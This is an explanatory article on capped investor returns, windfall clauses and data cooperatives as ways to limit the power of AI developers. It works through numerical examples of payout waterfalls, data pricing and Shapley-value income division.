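# Capped returns and data cooperatives: whether ownership rules can check the power of AI developers

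## What capped returns and data cooperatives are

A capped return is a limit on the total an investor may receive from a company, usually a multiple of the sum invested. A data cooperative is an organisation, owned and governed by its members, that pools their data and decides who may use it and on what terms. People who worry that a handful of companies will end up with most of the wealth and influence from artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed both of these ownership rules as remedies. The cap would send part of a successful developer's profits to a public purpose. The cooperative would let people bargain collectively with developers that want their data.

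Neither idea began with AI. Cooperatives are far older than computers, and so are limits on what investors may earn.

### Money and control

An ordinary share in a company combines a claim on money with control rights. The claim on money is normally the residual claim, the right to whatever is left once the company has paid everyone whose claim is fixed or capped. Control rights are the power to appoint directors, veto decisions or change the company's rules.

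In startups, investors' control tends to grow with their financial stake. The legal scholar Weiss (2026) describes the usual pattern in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. Founders begin with full control of the board. Each investor who leads a large funding round then typically gets a board seat, and investors can often veto major decisions. By the later rounds, investors may hold most of the seats.

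A company's founding documents can separate financial stake from control. According to Weiss, Microsoft had reportedly committed more than $13 billion to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but had only a non-voting observer role on the board that controlled the company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to elect some of its directors. Anthropic says the Trust's members have no financial stake in the company. The Trust's appointees came to hold a majority of the board. However, the founders kept a special class of share, and they and the employees together can overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

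A company that depends on one partner for capital or computing power may also have to give way to that partner, no matter who elects its directors. Weiss makes this criticism of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements.

### The forms and how they differ

Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a company that caps returns at ten times the investment. The investor can collect at most $100 million. If the stake is worth $60 million, the cap changes nothing. If it would have been worth $1 billion, the investor collects $100 million and the other $900 million goes to whoever holds the residual claim, which comes last in the company's waterfall (the order in which it pays its claimants). So a cap matters only after a very large success, and the choice of who holds the residual claim matters as much as the multiple. OpenAI adopted the best-known cap in 2019. It limited its first investors to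 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of others whom the company materially affects. Readers often confuse PBCs with capped-return companies, and OpenAI has used both forms. But the PBC form does not limit what shareholders may earn, and it does not by itself take votes away from them. Anthropic is a PBC, and its *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for a share listing, gives its name as "Anthropic, PBC". Its charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

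On the data side, the broadest term is "data intermediary", which means any organisation that stands between the people or firms data comes from and those who use it. A marketplace that bought journey records from carmakers and licensed them to insurers would count, even if the drivers owned no part of it and had never heard of it. The term therefore applies regardless of who controls the organisation.

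A data cooperative is an intermediary that its members own and govern. Fink (2024), in *Data cooperative*, gives the health-data cooperative MIDATA as an example. Members upload health data, can see which groups are using it and for what purpose, and can change or withdraw permission at any time. Fink describes three roles in most such systems. Members store data and elect the leadership, outside users (Fink calls them "queriers") pay or trade for access, and the cooperative runs the storage, security and consent systems between them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed one design, called Open Algorithms, in which the outside user never receives the data. The user sends in a question or an analysis, and the cooperative runs it on its own machines and returns only the answer. Keeping the data inside the cooperative matters because withdrawing consent has little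 effect once someone else has a copy.

Fink also warns that some organisations that call themselves data cooperatives are not cooperatives in law. Cooperative principles include democratic control by members, so an app that pays people for their data but gives them no control is a different sort of intermediary.

In a data trust, trustees hold people's data rights and owe those people a legal duty. The people themselves hold no shares and may not have votes. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) likewise distinguishes a trust, whose trustee is bound to the interests of the data subjects, from a cooperative, which its members own on the model of a credit union. If the patients of several clinics assigned a trustee the right to license their records, the trustee could turn down a drug company's offer without asking them. If the trustee instead accepted a bad offer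 in return for a favour, the patients would have to go to court, whereas a cooperative's members could vote out the board.

### The Collective Intelligence Project's whitepaper

Capped returns and data intermediaries have mostly had separate advocates, but a whitepaper from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) discusses both. Siddarth, Huang and Wang launched CIP as an incubator for new ways of governing "transformative technology", which they defined as advances highly likely to change society significantly.

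CIP began from a trilemma. It argued that most people who think about such technology assume they must give up progress, participation or safety. It called those who give up safety capitalist accelerationists. They trust profit-driven development, and CIP's examples included venture-funded startups racing to build general AI and private attempts to engineer the climate. Those who give up participation favour an authoritarian technocracy, in which only a few trusted bodies may develop dangerous technology and surveillance stops everyone else from doing so. Those who give up progress want local and democratic control and are ready to slow or stop technical advance to get it. CIP called this outcome shared stagnation.

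This is a way of sorting opinions, and CIP did not test whether the three goals conflict. In CIP's description, the public takes part in the market camp through "consumer choice and investor agency", so people's influence depends on what they can buy and fund.

CIP wrote that the "default container" for transformative technology is the startup funded by venture capital. It accepted that this model works well for companies with few physical assets, fast growth and little need for accountability. But it thought the model dangerous for infrastructure on which a society depends, and as the default way of distributing "exponential returns from AI advances". The first worry is about what gets built and who oversees it, and the second is about who collects the money. A limit on returns addresses the second much more directly.

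The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) planned to respond with a new kind of company, the "CI Corporation", as its first pilot. It described the company as a scalable, capped-returns model for developing and deploying technology. An early CIP brief, *Building The CI Corporation*, named two partners, the AI Objectives Institute and to.community, and scored eleven existing or proposed ways to finance a venture for readiness from 1 to 9. Cooperatives and benefit corporations scored 9. Trusts that own a company to serve a permanent purpose scored 7. Capped returns, the model at the centre of CIP's pilot, scored 2, the lowest score on the list, tied with pledges to give away extreme profits, which the brief called "still theoretical".

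The brief sketched a mechanism in which the company, whenever it issued shares, would write a matching call option requiring it to buy them back at an agreed price. The sketch is loose, since a call option ordinarily gives its holder a right to buy, not a duty. The mechanism still differs from OpenAI's ceiling on payouts in who keeps control, because an investor whose share is bought back loses any vote that came with it as well as the claim on future profits, while a ceiling can leave the vote in place.

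Data intermediaries had a smaller part. CIP wrote that the CI Corporation built on its earlier work on "developing data intermediary institutions", along with work on internet standards, decentralised governance and consortia for preventing pandemics. Its closing list of projects listed data intermediaries and the CI Corporation separately. The whitepaper contains no design for a company that both caps investors' returns and answers to a pool of data owners. Both ideas started from the view that the usual startup leaves out most of the people a technology affects.

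### What became of the CI Corporation

Nobody seems to have built it. CIP said in the whitepaper that it was already testing startup models with capped returns and wanted several of its alternative structures in use within eighteen months. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Intelligence Project* (2026) dates the public launch to 6 February 2023, so the eighteen months ended in August 2024.

By late 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project had shifted its focus to other work. Its *Alignment Assemblies* reports experiments with six bodies in industry, government and civil society, including exercises with about 1,000 Americans each that helped OpenAI and Anthropic find out what the public wanted from AI systems. *Shared Code*, the organisation's October 2024 set of proposals for AI companies, repeats the complaint about the default container almost word for word but offers different remedies. It proposes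 councils of workers and members of the public, trusts that lock in a company's purpose, and a "golden share" that would let an outside body stop specific violations of the mission, but it does not propose a cap on returns.

The Collective Intelligence Project's annual review *2024* covers public consultations across many countries and a platform on which communities could shape their own AI models. The next year's review, *Democracy and AI*, reports more than 10,000 participants in those consultations and adds Weval, a system for turning public priorities into tests of AI models. Neither review mentions the CI Corporation or any result from the capped-returns tests. CIP does not appear to have announced that it was giving up the pilot, or why. The low readiness score may be part of the reason, as may the sudden public interest in generative AI, which CIP described at the time as an opportunity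 for its assemblies. CIP itself is a conventional nonprofit and says it runs only on charitable donations.

CIP acknowledged a drawback to its change of course. Most public participation exercises, including its own, were "advisory", meaning that companies took part voluntarily and little held them to the outcome. A member of the public who answers a consultation has no control rights. The CI Corporation would at least have bound its investors by contract, but it never reached that stage, so evidence about return caps in AI has to come from companies that adopted them.

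### Three meanings of concentrated power

In the first trial of its worldwide consultations, with 1,200 participants in 68 countries, CIP found that more than three quarters would give up significant benefits to prevent a single actor from dominating AI. The result doesn't show what they feared about that dominance. "Concentrated power" can mean at least three things for an AI developer, and a rule that addresses one of them may not address the others.

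A developer can take most of the financial gains. The test is who receives the profits if the company becomes enormously valuable.

An AI developer can also decide alone how it builds its systems and what people may use them for. Anthropic conceded something similar when it wrote about "the outsized role we as developers play in selecting these values", meaning the values it trains into its models. This power is checked only if someone outside the company's leadership can block a decision or force a change. A charity could own a developer entirely and still leave this power unchecked, if one chief executive made every choice. CIP's *Shared Code* makes much the same distinction, listing sharing the benefits of AI and sharing its governance as separate items.

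The third meaning is political influence, the ability to shape taxes, regulation and public debate. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang, a co-founder of CIP, and Manning describe two routes to it. In the first, owners of AI grow rich enough to escape taxation and rewrite the rules, as earlier industrial magnates did. In the second, citizens lose influence even if AI owners never lobby. Governments listen to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work and taxes, so if AI systems came to produce most of the wealth, people living on public payments would have little bargaining power.

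A capped return addresses the first of these meanings by moving money away from investors. It affects decisions only indirectly, in the hope that people with less to gain will push less hard for profit. Its effect on politics depends on who gets the surplus. A cap might weaken Huang and Manning's first route by leaving private fortunes smaller, but the second would stay open if the surplus reached the public as charity, because people would still be recipients rather than owners. A PBC's stated purpose addresses the second meaning, but only by changing what directors must consider.

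Data cooperatives and data trusts also aim at the second meaning, control, and partly at the first when they charge for access. The control they offer is limited. Members of a data cooperative can vote in the cooperative but not in the AI company that wants their data. They can refuse a deal or attach conditions to it, so their influence depends on how much the developer needs their data and whether it can get similar data elsewhere. Neither cooperatives nor trusts directly target political influence, although a large membership organisation might acquire some of its own.

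## The case for capping investors' returns

The case for a cap begins with the cost of building advanced AI. When OpenAI (2019) announced its "capped-profit" company, it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff. It knew of no legal form that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, and ordinary shares would have entitled investors to all the profit left after the company met its other obligations.

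OpenAI was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people. If it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees. The cap reserved that excess for its nonprofit.

In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, written the day after OpenAI LP was announced, the machine-learning researcher Irpan found that the plan's defenders were mostly people who took near-term AGI seriously. They saw a for-profit arm as a necessary evil, because a developer without capital would neither build AGI nor have a say in policy about it. People who thought AGI was far off didn't expect a surplus, so they had less reason to care where it went.

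Another argument for a cap is fairness. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Windfall Clause* that the public has heavily subsidised AI by paying for basic research and engineers' education, and that people everywhere bear its risks. They add that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. They were defending a different rule, but the same reasons support a cap.

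### The waterfall, step by step

Suppose investors put $2 billion into a developer, with their returns capped at ten times that amount. The company first pays its suppliers, staff and lenders, as well as its taxes. Any money it then distributes goes to the investors until they have received $20 billion in total. The rest goes to a charity that holds the residual claim. The cap covers all payments over the years, so investors who have already collected $15 billion in dividends can receive only $5 billion more if someone buys the company.

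| Total distributed | Investors receive | Public purpose receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $0 |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $20 billion | $980 billion |

Even at $20 billion, when investors have made a very good return of ten times their money, the charity has nothing, but at $1 trillion it has 98% of the total.

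Paying the charity from the start would change the results when total payouts are small. If the charity took a fifth of every distribution from the beginning, it would have $1 billion after total payouts of $5 billion, and $4 billion after $20 billion. The investors would reach their cap only after total payouts of $25 billion. At $100 billion and above, the charity would end up with the same amount as in the table.

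*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a 2023 passage in which the columnist Matt Levine imagines OpenAI's investors reaching their cap. In his scenario, the investors wail, but they agreed to the terms, so the company hands them a cheque for their capped return and goes back to working for humanity.

### What investors give up

Supporters of such limits argue that investors lose little, because the limits apply only to extreme success, which is so unlikely that it barely affects what a stake is worth today. O'Keefe and colleagues make this argument about their own proposal. Whether the argument holds depends on how large that success would be as well as how likely it is.

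In an example with invented odds, the same $2 billion investment has a 70% chance of returning nothing, a 20% chance of returning $5 billion, a 9% chance of $20 billion, a 0.9% chance of $100 billion and a 0.1% chance of $1,000 billion. Without a cap, the investors' stake is worth $4.7 billion on average, before any discount for waiting. A cap of ten times their investment, or $20 billion, reduces that to $3.0 billion. The cap has only a 1% chance of taking effect, but it removes 36% of the expected value. With a cap of 100 times, or $200 billion, the loss falls to 17%.

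Under a cap, then, investors who ignore the one-in-a-thousand outcome give up little, but those who invest mainly for that outcome give up a lot. People who back a company because it might build AGI are partly paying for that outcome, so the argument is weaker for AI developers than for most companies. Critics go further and say caps drive capital away. OpenAI's first cap, however, was loose by the standards of startup investing. Irpan judged that 100 times the original investment is about what an early investor makes on a really good startup, though less than on the very best.

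### How time changes a cap

A cap set as a multiple of the money invested does not depend on how long investors wait, but their annual return does. Investors who put in all their money at the start and take out 100 times as much earn about 58% a year, compounded, if they wait ten years, and about 26% if they wait twenty. Under a cap of ten times, they earn at most about 26% a year over ten years and 12% over twenty. Few people would accept 12% a year as the best possible result of a venture that will probably fail, so a low cap suits a company that expects to pay out soon.

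A company can compensate investors for waiting by letting the cap rise over time. A cap that rises 20% a year reaches about six times its original level after ten years and about 38 times after twenty. In the worked example, the investors' limit would grow from $20 billion to about $124 billion after ten years. If the company then distributed $100 billion, the charity would get nothing, instead of the $80 billion it would get under a fixed cap. If the company distributed $1,000 billion, the charity would get about $876 billion.

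A cap that rises 20% a year also produces no surplus from investors whose stakes grow by 20% a year or less, however large the company becomes.

### Whether a cap discourages dangerous risks

Some people support a cap because it might change how developers behave, as well as for the money. The Collective Intelligence Project warned of catastrophic results if profit-maximising markets direct the development of AI systems that are themselves built to maximise a reward. Supporters argue that if investors gain nothing from profits above the cap, they have less reason to press for dangerous shortcuts to reach them.

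This can be true, depending on the level of the cap. Suppose the company in the example must choose between a careful plan, which is certain to yield $20 billion, and a reckless one, which has a one-in-five chance of yielding $1 trillion and otherwise yields nothing.

| Cap | Careful plan, value to investors | Reckless plan, average value to investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $20 billion | $200 billion |
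| 10 times | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| 100 times | $20 billion | $40 billion |

The cap of ten times makes investors prefer the safer choice. The cap of 100 times reduces the reward for the reckless choice but still leaves it twice as high as the reward for the safer one. A cap discourages a gamble only when the safer choice would already bring investors close to their limit, and a young company with a cap of 100 times is far from that point. Even a low cap has no effect on gambles whose winnings don't exceed it. With a cap of ten times, investors offered either a certain $5 billion or an even chance of $20 billion have the same reason to gamble as investors with no cap. A cap also doesn't make investors pay for harm to outsiders, since the most they can lose is the $2 billion they put in.

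Under the tenfold cap, the charity would receive nothing from the careful plan and an average of $196 billion from the reckless one. If it controls the company and judges itself by how much it can give away, it has a strong financial reason to choose the reckless plan. Its trustees may care more about safety than money, but then the protection comes from their judgement rather than the cap.

A shared limit might do more to calm a race between developers. If the winner had to give most of its gains to the public, the others would lose less by coming second and would have less reason to cut corners. That works only if the main competitors all accept similar limits and trust each other to honour them. OpenAI approached the same problem differently, saying it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got little or nothing, to avoid a race that would make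 safety hard to prioritise. It could have made this promise without a cap, because a separate part of its investors' contracts put its charter ahead of their financial stake.

### Choices in designing a cap

A company can cap returns for each investor or for all investors together. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and expected later investors to accept lower multiples. Even at lower multiples, each new investment raises the total that investors can collect. If the developer in the example raised another $20 billion with a cap of five times, the new investors could collect up to $100 billion, and the charity would have to wait until the company had distributed $120 billion. A single cap for all investors would keep that amount from growing. But each new investor would then need a share of the existing investors' allowance, and the existing investors might refuse to give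 it up.

The cap also has to stay with a stake when its owner sells it. An investor whose returns are capped at $100 million and who has already received $60 million should be able to sell a claim to only the remaining $40 million. If the buyer got a new cap based on the purchase price, investors could raise the cap by trading with each other.

It is harder to cap returns for employees than for investors. If employees hold ordinary uncapped shares, they take part of the surplus that would otherwise go to the public purpose, and the people who build the technology keep the incentive that the cap was supposed to weaken. OpenAI capped returns for both groups. But a worker who gets shares as pay has invested no cash, so the contract has to set the cap as a multiple of something else, such as the value of the shares when the company granted them.

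Someone also has to decide who may change the cap. Irpan reported that critics asked in 2019 how anyone could know the cap would not later rise from 100 times to 1,000 times. If the company and its investors can raise the cap on their own, they can take money from the charity without its consent.

The choice of recipient is partly political. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that whoever distributes such money should do as much good as possible with each dollar, guard against misuse, have public legitimacy and be acceptable to the companies that pay. They admit these aims can conflict. A foundation run by experts might spend the money well but give the public no say. A national government answers to voters, but would probably spend most of the money on its own citizens. The Future of Life Institute describes another option, a "Windfall Trust" that would belong to all of humanity, with a share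 for everyone born on Earth.

### The windfall clause

The windfall clause is the best-known alternative to a cap. A company that signs one makes a binding promise to donate part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe and colleagues then worked it out in detail at the University of Oxford, and OpenAI was among their funders.

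Their illustrative version works like income tax. It divides a company's annual pre-tax profit into bands defined as shares of world economic output, and the company owes a higher percentage of the profit in each successive band.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that band owed |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

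In 2018 Apple's profits came to about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. The team found only one firm in the second band, the oil company Saudi Aramco, and no company in history that had reached the third. The small payments in the second band are meant to get a company used to paying, and to make it harder for the company to argue later that it never intended the promise to be binding.

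O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when they estimate world output will be $268 trillion. The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to about $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profits.

The clause would take far less than a cap from a very successful company. In a world economy of $100 trillion, a company with a $1 trillion profit would owe $9 billion under the clause. If it distributed that $1 trillion through the waterfall in the worked example, the public purpose would receive $980 billion. The clause never takes more than half of any extra dollar, and it sets no limit on what a shareholder can earn. But a company that already has ordinary shareholders could adopt the clause without rewriting each investor's terms, because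 the company itself makes the promise.

A company's directors normally have to act in the company's interests, so the authors had to explain why directors could promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. They concentrated on Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. Its courts allow charitable gifts that are reasonable in size and that directors can believe will help the company, for example by improving its reputation. To judge what is reasonable, the courts have looked to the limit on tax deductions for corporate giving. The authors put that limit at 10% of taxable income, which is less than a company deep in the third band would owe.

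O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company makes it. They suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. Discounting at 10% a year, they value the payments at $65 billion if the windfall happens, or about $649 million given the 1% chance. That was about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Their formula takes 10% off for each year of waiting. The usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives an expected cost of about $1.1 billion, which is still small for a large technology company. They compare the promise to the share options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were defensible as pay at the time and later brought gains of more than $5 billion.

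The argument depends on companies signing early. As a windfall becomes more likely, the promise's expected cost rises and directors find it harder to justify. The paper calls the project time-sensitive for this reason.

They also argue that a court would enforce the promise. The organisation receiving the money could give something in return, such as setting up programmes to distribute it, which would make the agreement an ordinary contract. American courts also often enforce promises to charities that have relied on them. However, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a later legal analysis, found differences from Delaware law that could make a clause difficult to enforce in the United Kingdom.

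A company might instead try to avoid paying. If it moved profits into a subsidiary, a well-drafted clause would still count them. If it sold its AI to a company that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. O'Keefe and colleagues are less confident about a company rich enough to bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They accept that a tax would have more democratic legitimacy, and they would welcome one. They defend the clause mainly because companies could sign it before any government acted and it could send money across borders.

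No major AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. AABoyles (2020) posted the question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* on the forecasting site Metaculus, with a deadline of 2025, and it resolved as "No".

Anthropic has since come closest. O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested a version in which a company gives shares to a nonprofit once its profits or market value pass a set level. Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, and its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the value of the first 5% at about $74 billion on 23 November 2026.

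The additions depend on the board's discretion, however, and Anthropic owns the fund outright, so no outside body can demand payment as it could under a windfall clause. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the fund's legal form also exempts it from the rule that foundations pay out at least 5% of their assets. The formula can also be read in two ways. If Anthropic's value rose tenfold, the board could add 10% of the company if each 50% step builds on the one before, or 36% if each step is half the original baseline. Canelakes reports that Anthropic plans to give more detail on these milestones. Its seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, but the company's listing documents describe those pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, while the other shareholders' returns have no limit.

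## The case for owning data collectively

AI developers train their systems on articles, photographs, code and other material from millions of people, including the ratings that paid workers give to a model's answers. Supporters of data cooperatives argue that a developer needs this material as a whole but rarely needs any one person's part of it. A person bargaining alone therefore gets almost nothing, and only a group can negotiate for more.

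The known data deals fit this account. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 deals, only six of which mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data. Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and passed none of it to the volunteers who wrote its posts. The list is incomplete because many deals are private, but *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a separate list, where only 7 of 24 major deals paid the original creators. One exception is the newspaper *Le Monde*, whose journalists get 25% of the revenue because their union was strong enough to demand it.

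### Data as labour

Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2017) objected in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* that companies treat user data as capital, as if the companies had created it by watching willing people. This ignores users' part in making the data, gives them little reason to supply good data, and leaves the gains with a few firms.

Lanier and Weyl, in a commentary also titled *Should we treat data as labor?*, add that data work might give people an income and a source of meaning if AI takes over their jobs. They blame the low price of data on monopsony, a market with so few buyers that each can hold the price down by buying less. Their remedies include more competition between buyers and "data labor unions", which could negotiate pay and call strikes. The unions could also certify the quality of members' data, which would give developers some reason to want them.

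*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) describes a cause of low data prices other than monopsony. A user who shares her data also reveals something about people like her. Those people then have less privacy left to protect, so they accept less for their own data. In this model, competition between platforms does not correct the low price and can make matters worse. If the model is right, breaking up the large buyers would not be enough, and the sellers would have to organise.

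### The $99 and the $1

Suppose a developer is building a voice assistant and wants recordings of people speaking. Recordings from *n* people are worth this much to it:

$10 million × n / (n + 1,000)

The numbers are invented, but the formula is realistic in that each new person adds less than the one before. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites many studies that found such diminishing returns across different algorithms and uses.

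Recordings from 100,000 people are worth about $9.9 million, or $99 a person. If one person leaves, though, the developer loses only about $1. A developer that negotiates with each person separately has no reason to pay any of them more than that.

| People | Value to the developer | Average per person | Loss if one person leaves | Total cost if everyone gets that amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
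| 1,000 | $5.0 million | $5,000 | $2,501 | $2.5 million |
| 10,000 | $9.1 million | $909 | $83 | $827,000 |
| 100,000 | $9.9 million | $99 | $0.98 | $98,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10.0 million | $10 | $0.01 | $10,000 |

The last column falls as the dataset grows, so the developer pays less in total for a million people's recordings than for a thousand people's. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan derived a similar but more general result in *The Economics of Social Data* (2020). In their model, an intermediary buys shoppers' data and sells it to a producer, which uses it to set prices. As the number of shoppers grows, the payment to each one shrinks towards zero and the total paid stays below a fixed limit, while the intermediary's profit keeps rising. This result depends on the intermediary collecting anonymous data, because the payment to each person stays above zero if it passes on shoppers' identities.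 The model was not about AI, but AI training seems closer to the anonymous case, since a developer mostly wants general patterns rather than facts about particular people.

A data cooperative tries to capture the difference between $1 and $99 per person. If all 100,000 people negotiate through it, the developer stands to lose $9.9 million instead of $1. If the developer and the cooperative split that value evenly, each member would get about $49.50 before the cooperative's costs. This assumes that the cooperative can withhold nearly all the recordings at once.

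Even a complete victory would bring each member only $99, and only $10 in a pool of a million people, so the money is a weak reason for most people to join. Control over how developers use the data may be a better reason.

### From withholding data to bargaining over it

Data leverage is the influence people have over a company because its technology depends on their data. Vincent, Li and colleagues describe three ways to use it. People can go on a data strike by withholding or deleting their data, poison the data by supplying misleading material, or give their data to a competitor they prefer.

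People acting alone tend to be bad at withholding their data from companies. Vincent and colleagues cite a survey in which half the respondents were interested in changing how they used a company's technology as a protest, and 30% were already doing so. But they also cite research on the dating app Grindr, which found that most people who deleted the app did not try to close their accounts or erase their data, so the company still had that data.

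In *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops*, Malchik and Feigenbaum (2022) propose an organisation that would coordinate such action, and compare it to a labour union. Their cooperative doesn't need to sell any data. They built a search tool that moves websites up or down the results according to labels that the cooperative and its members choose. If enough members pushed down pages with cookie banners, for example, publishers would lose visitors until they removed the banners.

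Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, make the most ambitious argument for pooling data. They start from the cost of copying. In a competitive market, the price of a good tends to fall to the cost of producing one more unit. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so its price tends towards zero, however much it cost to produce. Societies have dealt with this through copyright and patents, secrecy, public funding and monopoly.

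Information also used to have some protection because it was hard to use. Extracting a valuable insight from thousands of published papers took skill and time. Vincent, Prewitt and Li argue that AI is removing this obstacle, so what matters is who has the capital to act on the insight. Suppose a laboratory publishes a recipe for a better battery. Many companies might use AI to find it within a day, but only a company that can afford a factory will profit from it. At the extreme, this would lead to what they call a "capital singularity", in which very few actors, or even one, hold financial, informational and market power.

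They argue that making all data public would not help, because the richest actors can do the most with it. They want trusted representatives of large groups, such as journalists, scientists or the users of a service, to hold information and negotiate the terms of its release, including payment, permitted uses and what the developer must report. Competition authorities might treat this joint bargaining as a cartel, so the three also ask regulators for a "safe harbor", a rule stating that such groups do not break antitrust law. They accept that labour, too, could form cartels that harm markets.

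This is a theoretical argument, and one step in it looks weak. AI models are also information, and Vincent, Prewitt and Li themselves note that laboratories try to train on the output of their rivals' leading models. Cheap copying could therefore reduce developers' profits as well as writers' incomes. The argument works best for owners of things nobody can copy cheaply, such as data centres and factories. Collective bargaining over data could claim some of those owners' income, but they would still own the assets.

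### How a data cooperative operates

Suppose the 100,000 speakers form a cooperative. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) distinguishes cooperatives, which mainly govern data among their members, from data unions, which mainly negotiate with outsiders. A cooperative that deals with AI developers has to do both.

People who meet a data cooperative's conditions, such as speaking a particular language, can choose to join. The cooperative has to check that each applicant is a real person who isn't already a member, because every member normally has one vote and a share of the income. It may charge dues, which Malchik and Feigenbaum consider the simplest way to fund a cooperative.

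Each member then gives the cooperative a mandate, which is permission to act for her within certain limits. Hers might allow speech recognition but not voice cloning, last two years and let her withdraw at a month's notice. The hardest question is whether the mandate should be exclusive. If members may also sell their recordings elsewhere, the developer can bypass the cooperative and offer each member $2. That is more than one recording adds, but the developer could buy all of them for only $200,000. An exclusive mandate prevents this, but members lose some of the personal control over their data that may have led them to join.

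Next, the members' recordings go into a pool. Mendonça and colleagues say that members should keep ownership of their data, with the cooperative acting as steward. The cooperative puts the recordings into a common format and notes who supplied each one and what that person agreed to. It can't pay contributors without a record of who they are. Dataset owners often neglect such records. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% had gaps in their licence information.

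The members cannot vote on every request, so they vote on general rules and elect a committee to oversee them. Mendonça and colleagues also recommend logging every access so that members can check what happened. If an advertising company asked to analyse the emotions in people's voices and the rules didn't cover this, the committee could refuse or ask the members to decide. Members have equal votes even when their data isn't equally valuable. A speaker of a rare dialect, whose recordings the developer wants most, can be outvoted by people whose recordings it hardly needs.

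The developer will want to see the data before agreeing to a licence, but anyone who can examine data can also copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the "verification paradox". To address it, Jia and colleagues suggest training small models on a sample in a controlled setting and using the results to estimate what the full dataset would add. Existing deals offer some guide to prices. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report $1 to $4 a minute for video, $5,000 a title for HarperCollins books and more than $250 million over five years for News Corp's journalism.

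A flat fee is simple. A share of revenue pays more if the product succeeds, but the cooperative has to check the developer's accounts. The licence also has to cover what happens when it ends, because a trained model keeps what it has learned even if the developer deletes the recordings. The cooperative uses the income to pay its costs, may put some into a reserve, and divides the rest.

### Ways to divide the income

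Suppose the cooperative has $4 million to distribute. Equal shares would give each member $40. This method costs little to administer and fits the principle of one member, one vote. But a member who recorded one careless minute would get as much as one who recorded ten careful hours, and the best contributors may leave for a buyer that pays them more.

Payment by volume, such as a fixed rate per minute, rewards extra hours of speech, but it also rewards padding. It pays the same for the first hour of a rare accent as for another hour of a common one, which the developer may have no use for.

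The cooperative could instead estimate what each person's data contributes. The simplest method, leave-one-out, compares the model's value with and without that person's data. In the recording example, this gives each member 98 cents, or $98,000 in all. Most of the $4 million would not be assigned to anyone, and each member would get only the price she joined the cooperative to avoid.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this. It is the average value a person adds to the pool across every order in which people could have joined. In the recording example, the first person to join adds $9,990 and the last adds 98 cents. Since everyone is equally likely to be in any position, everyone's average is $99. So when members' data is interchangeable, the Shapley value is an equal share.

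The methods give different results when people's data differs. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same common accent and Chloe has a rare one. The first recording of the common accent is worth $60, a second adds nothing, and Chloe's recording is worth $40.

| Method | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 | $100 |
| Leave-one-out | $0 | $0 | $40 | $40 |
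| Shapley value | $30 | $30 | $40 | $100 |

Ana adds $60 if she joins before Ben and nothing if she joins after him, so her average is $30. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes the method as the only one that meets four fairness conditions. The payments add up to the whole value, equal contributors get equal payments, those who add nothing get nothing, and payments for separate tasks can be added together.

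But Ana can cheat. If she uploads a copy of her recording under a second name, three identical recordings share the $60. Ana collects $40 and Ben's payment falls to $20. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows that people can gain by cheating even without copying data. When two people's datasets are useful only together, each person gets half, but a person who splits her dataset between two names gets two thirds. The paper proves that no payment rule can both pay every registered name its exact Shapley value and stop people from gaining by using several names.

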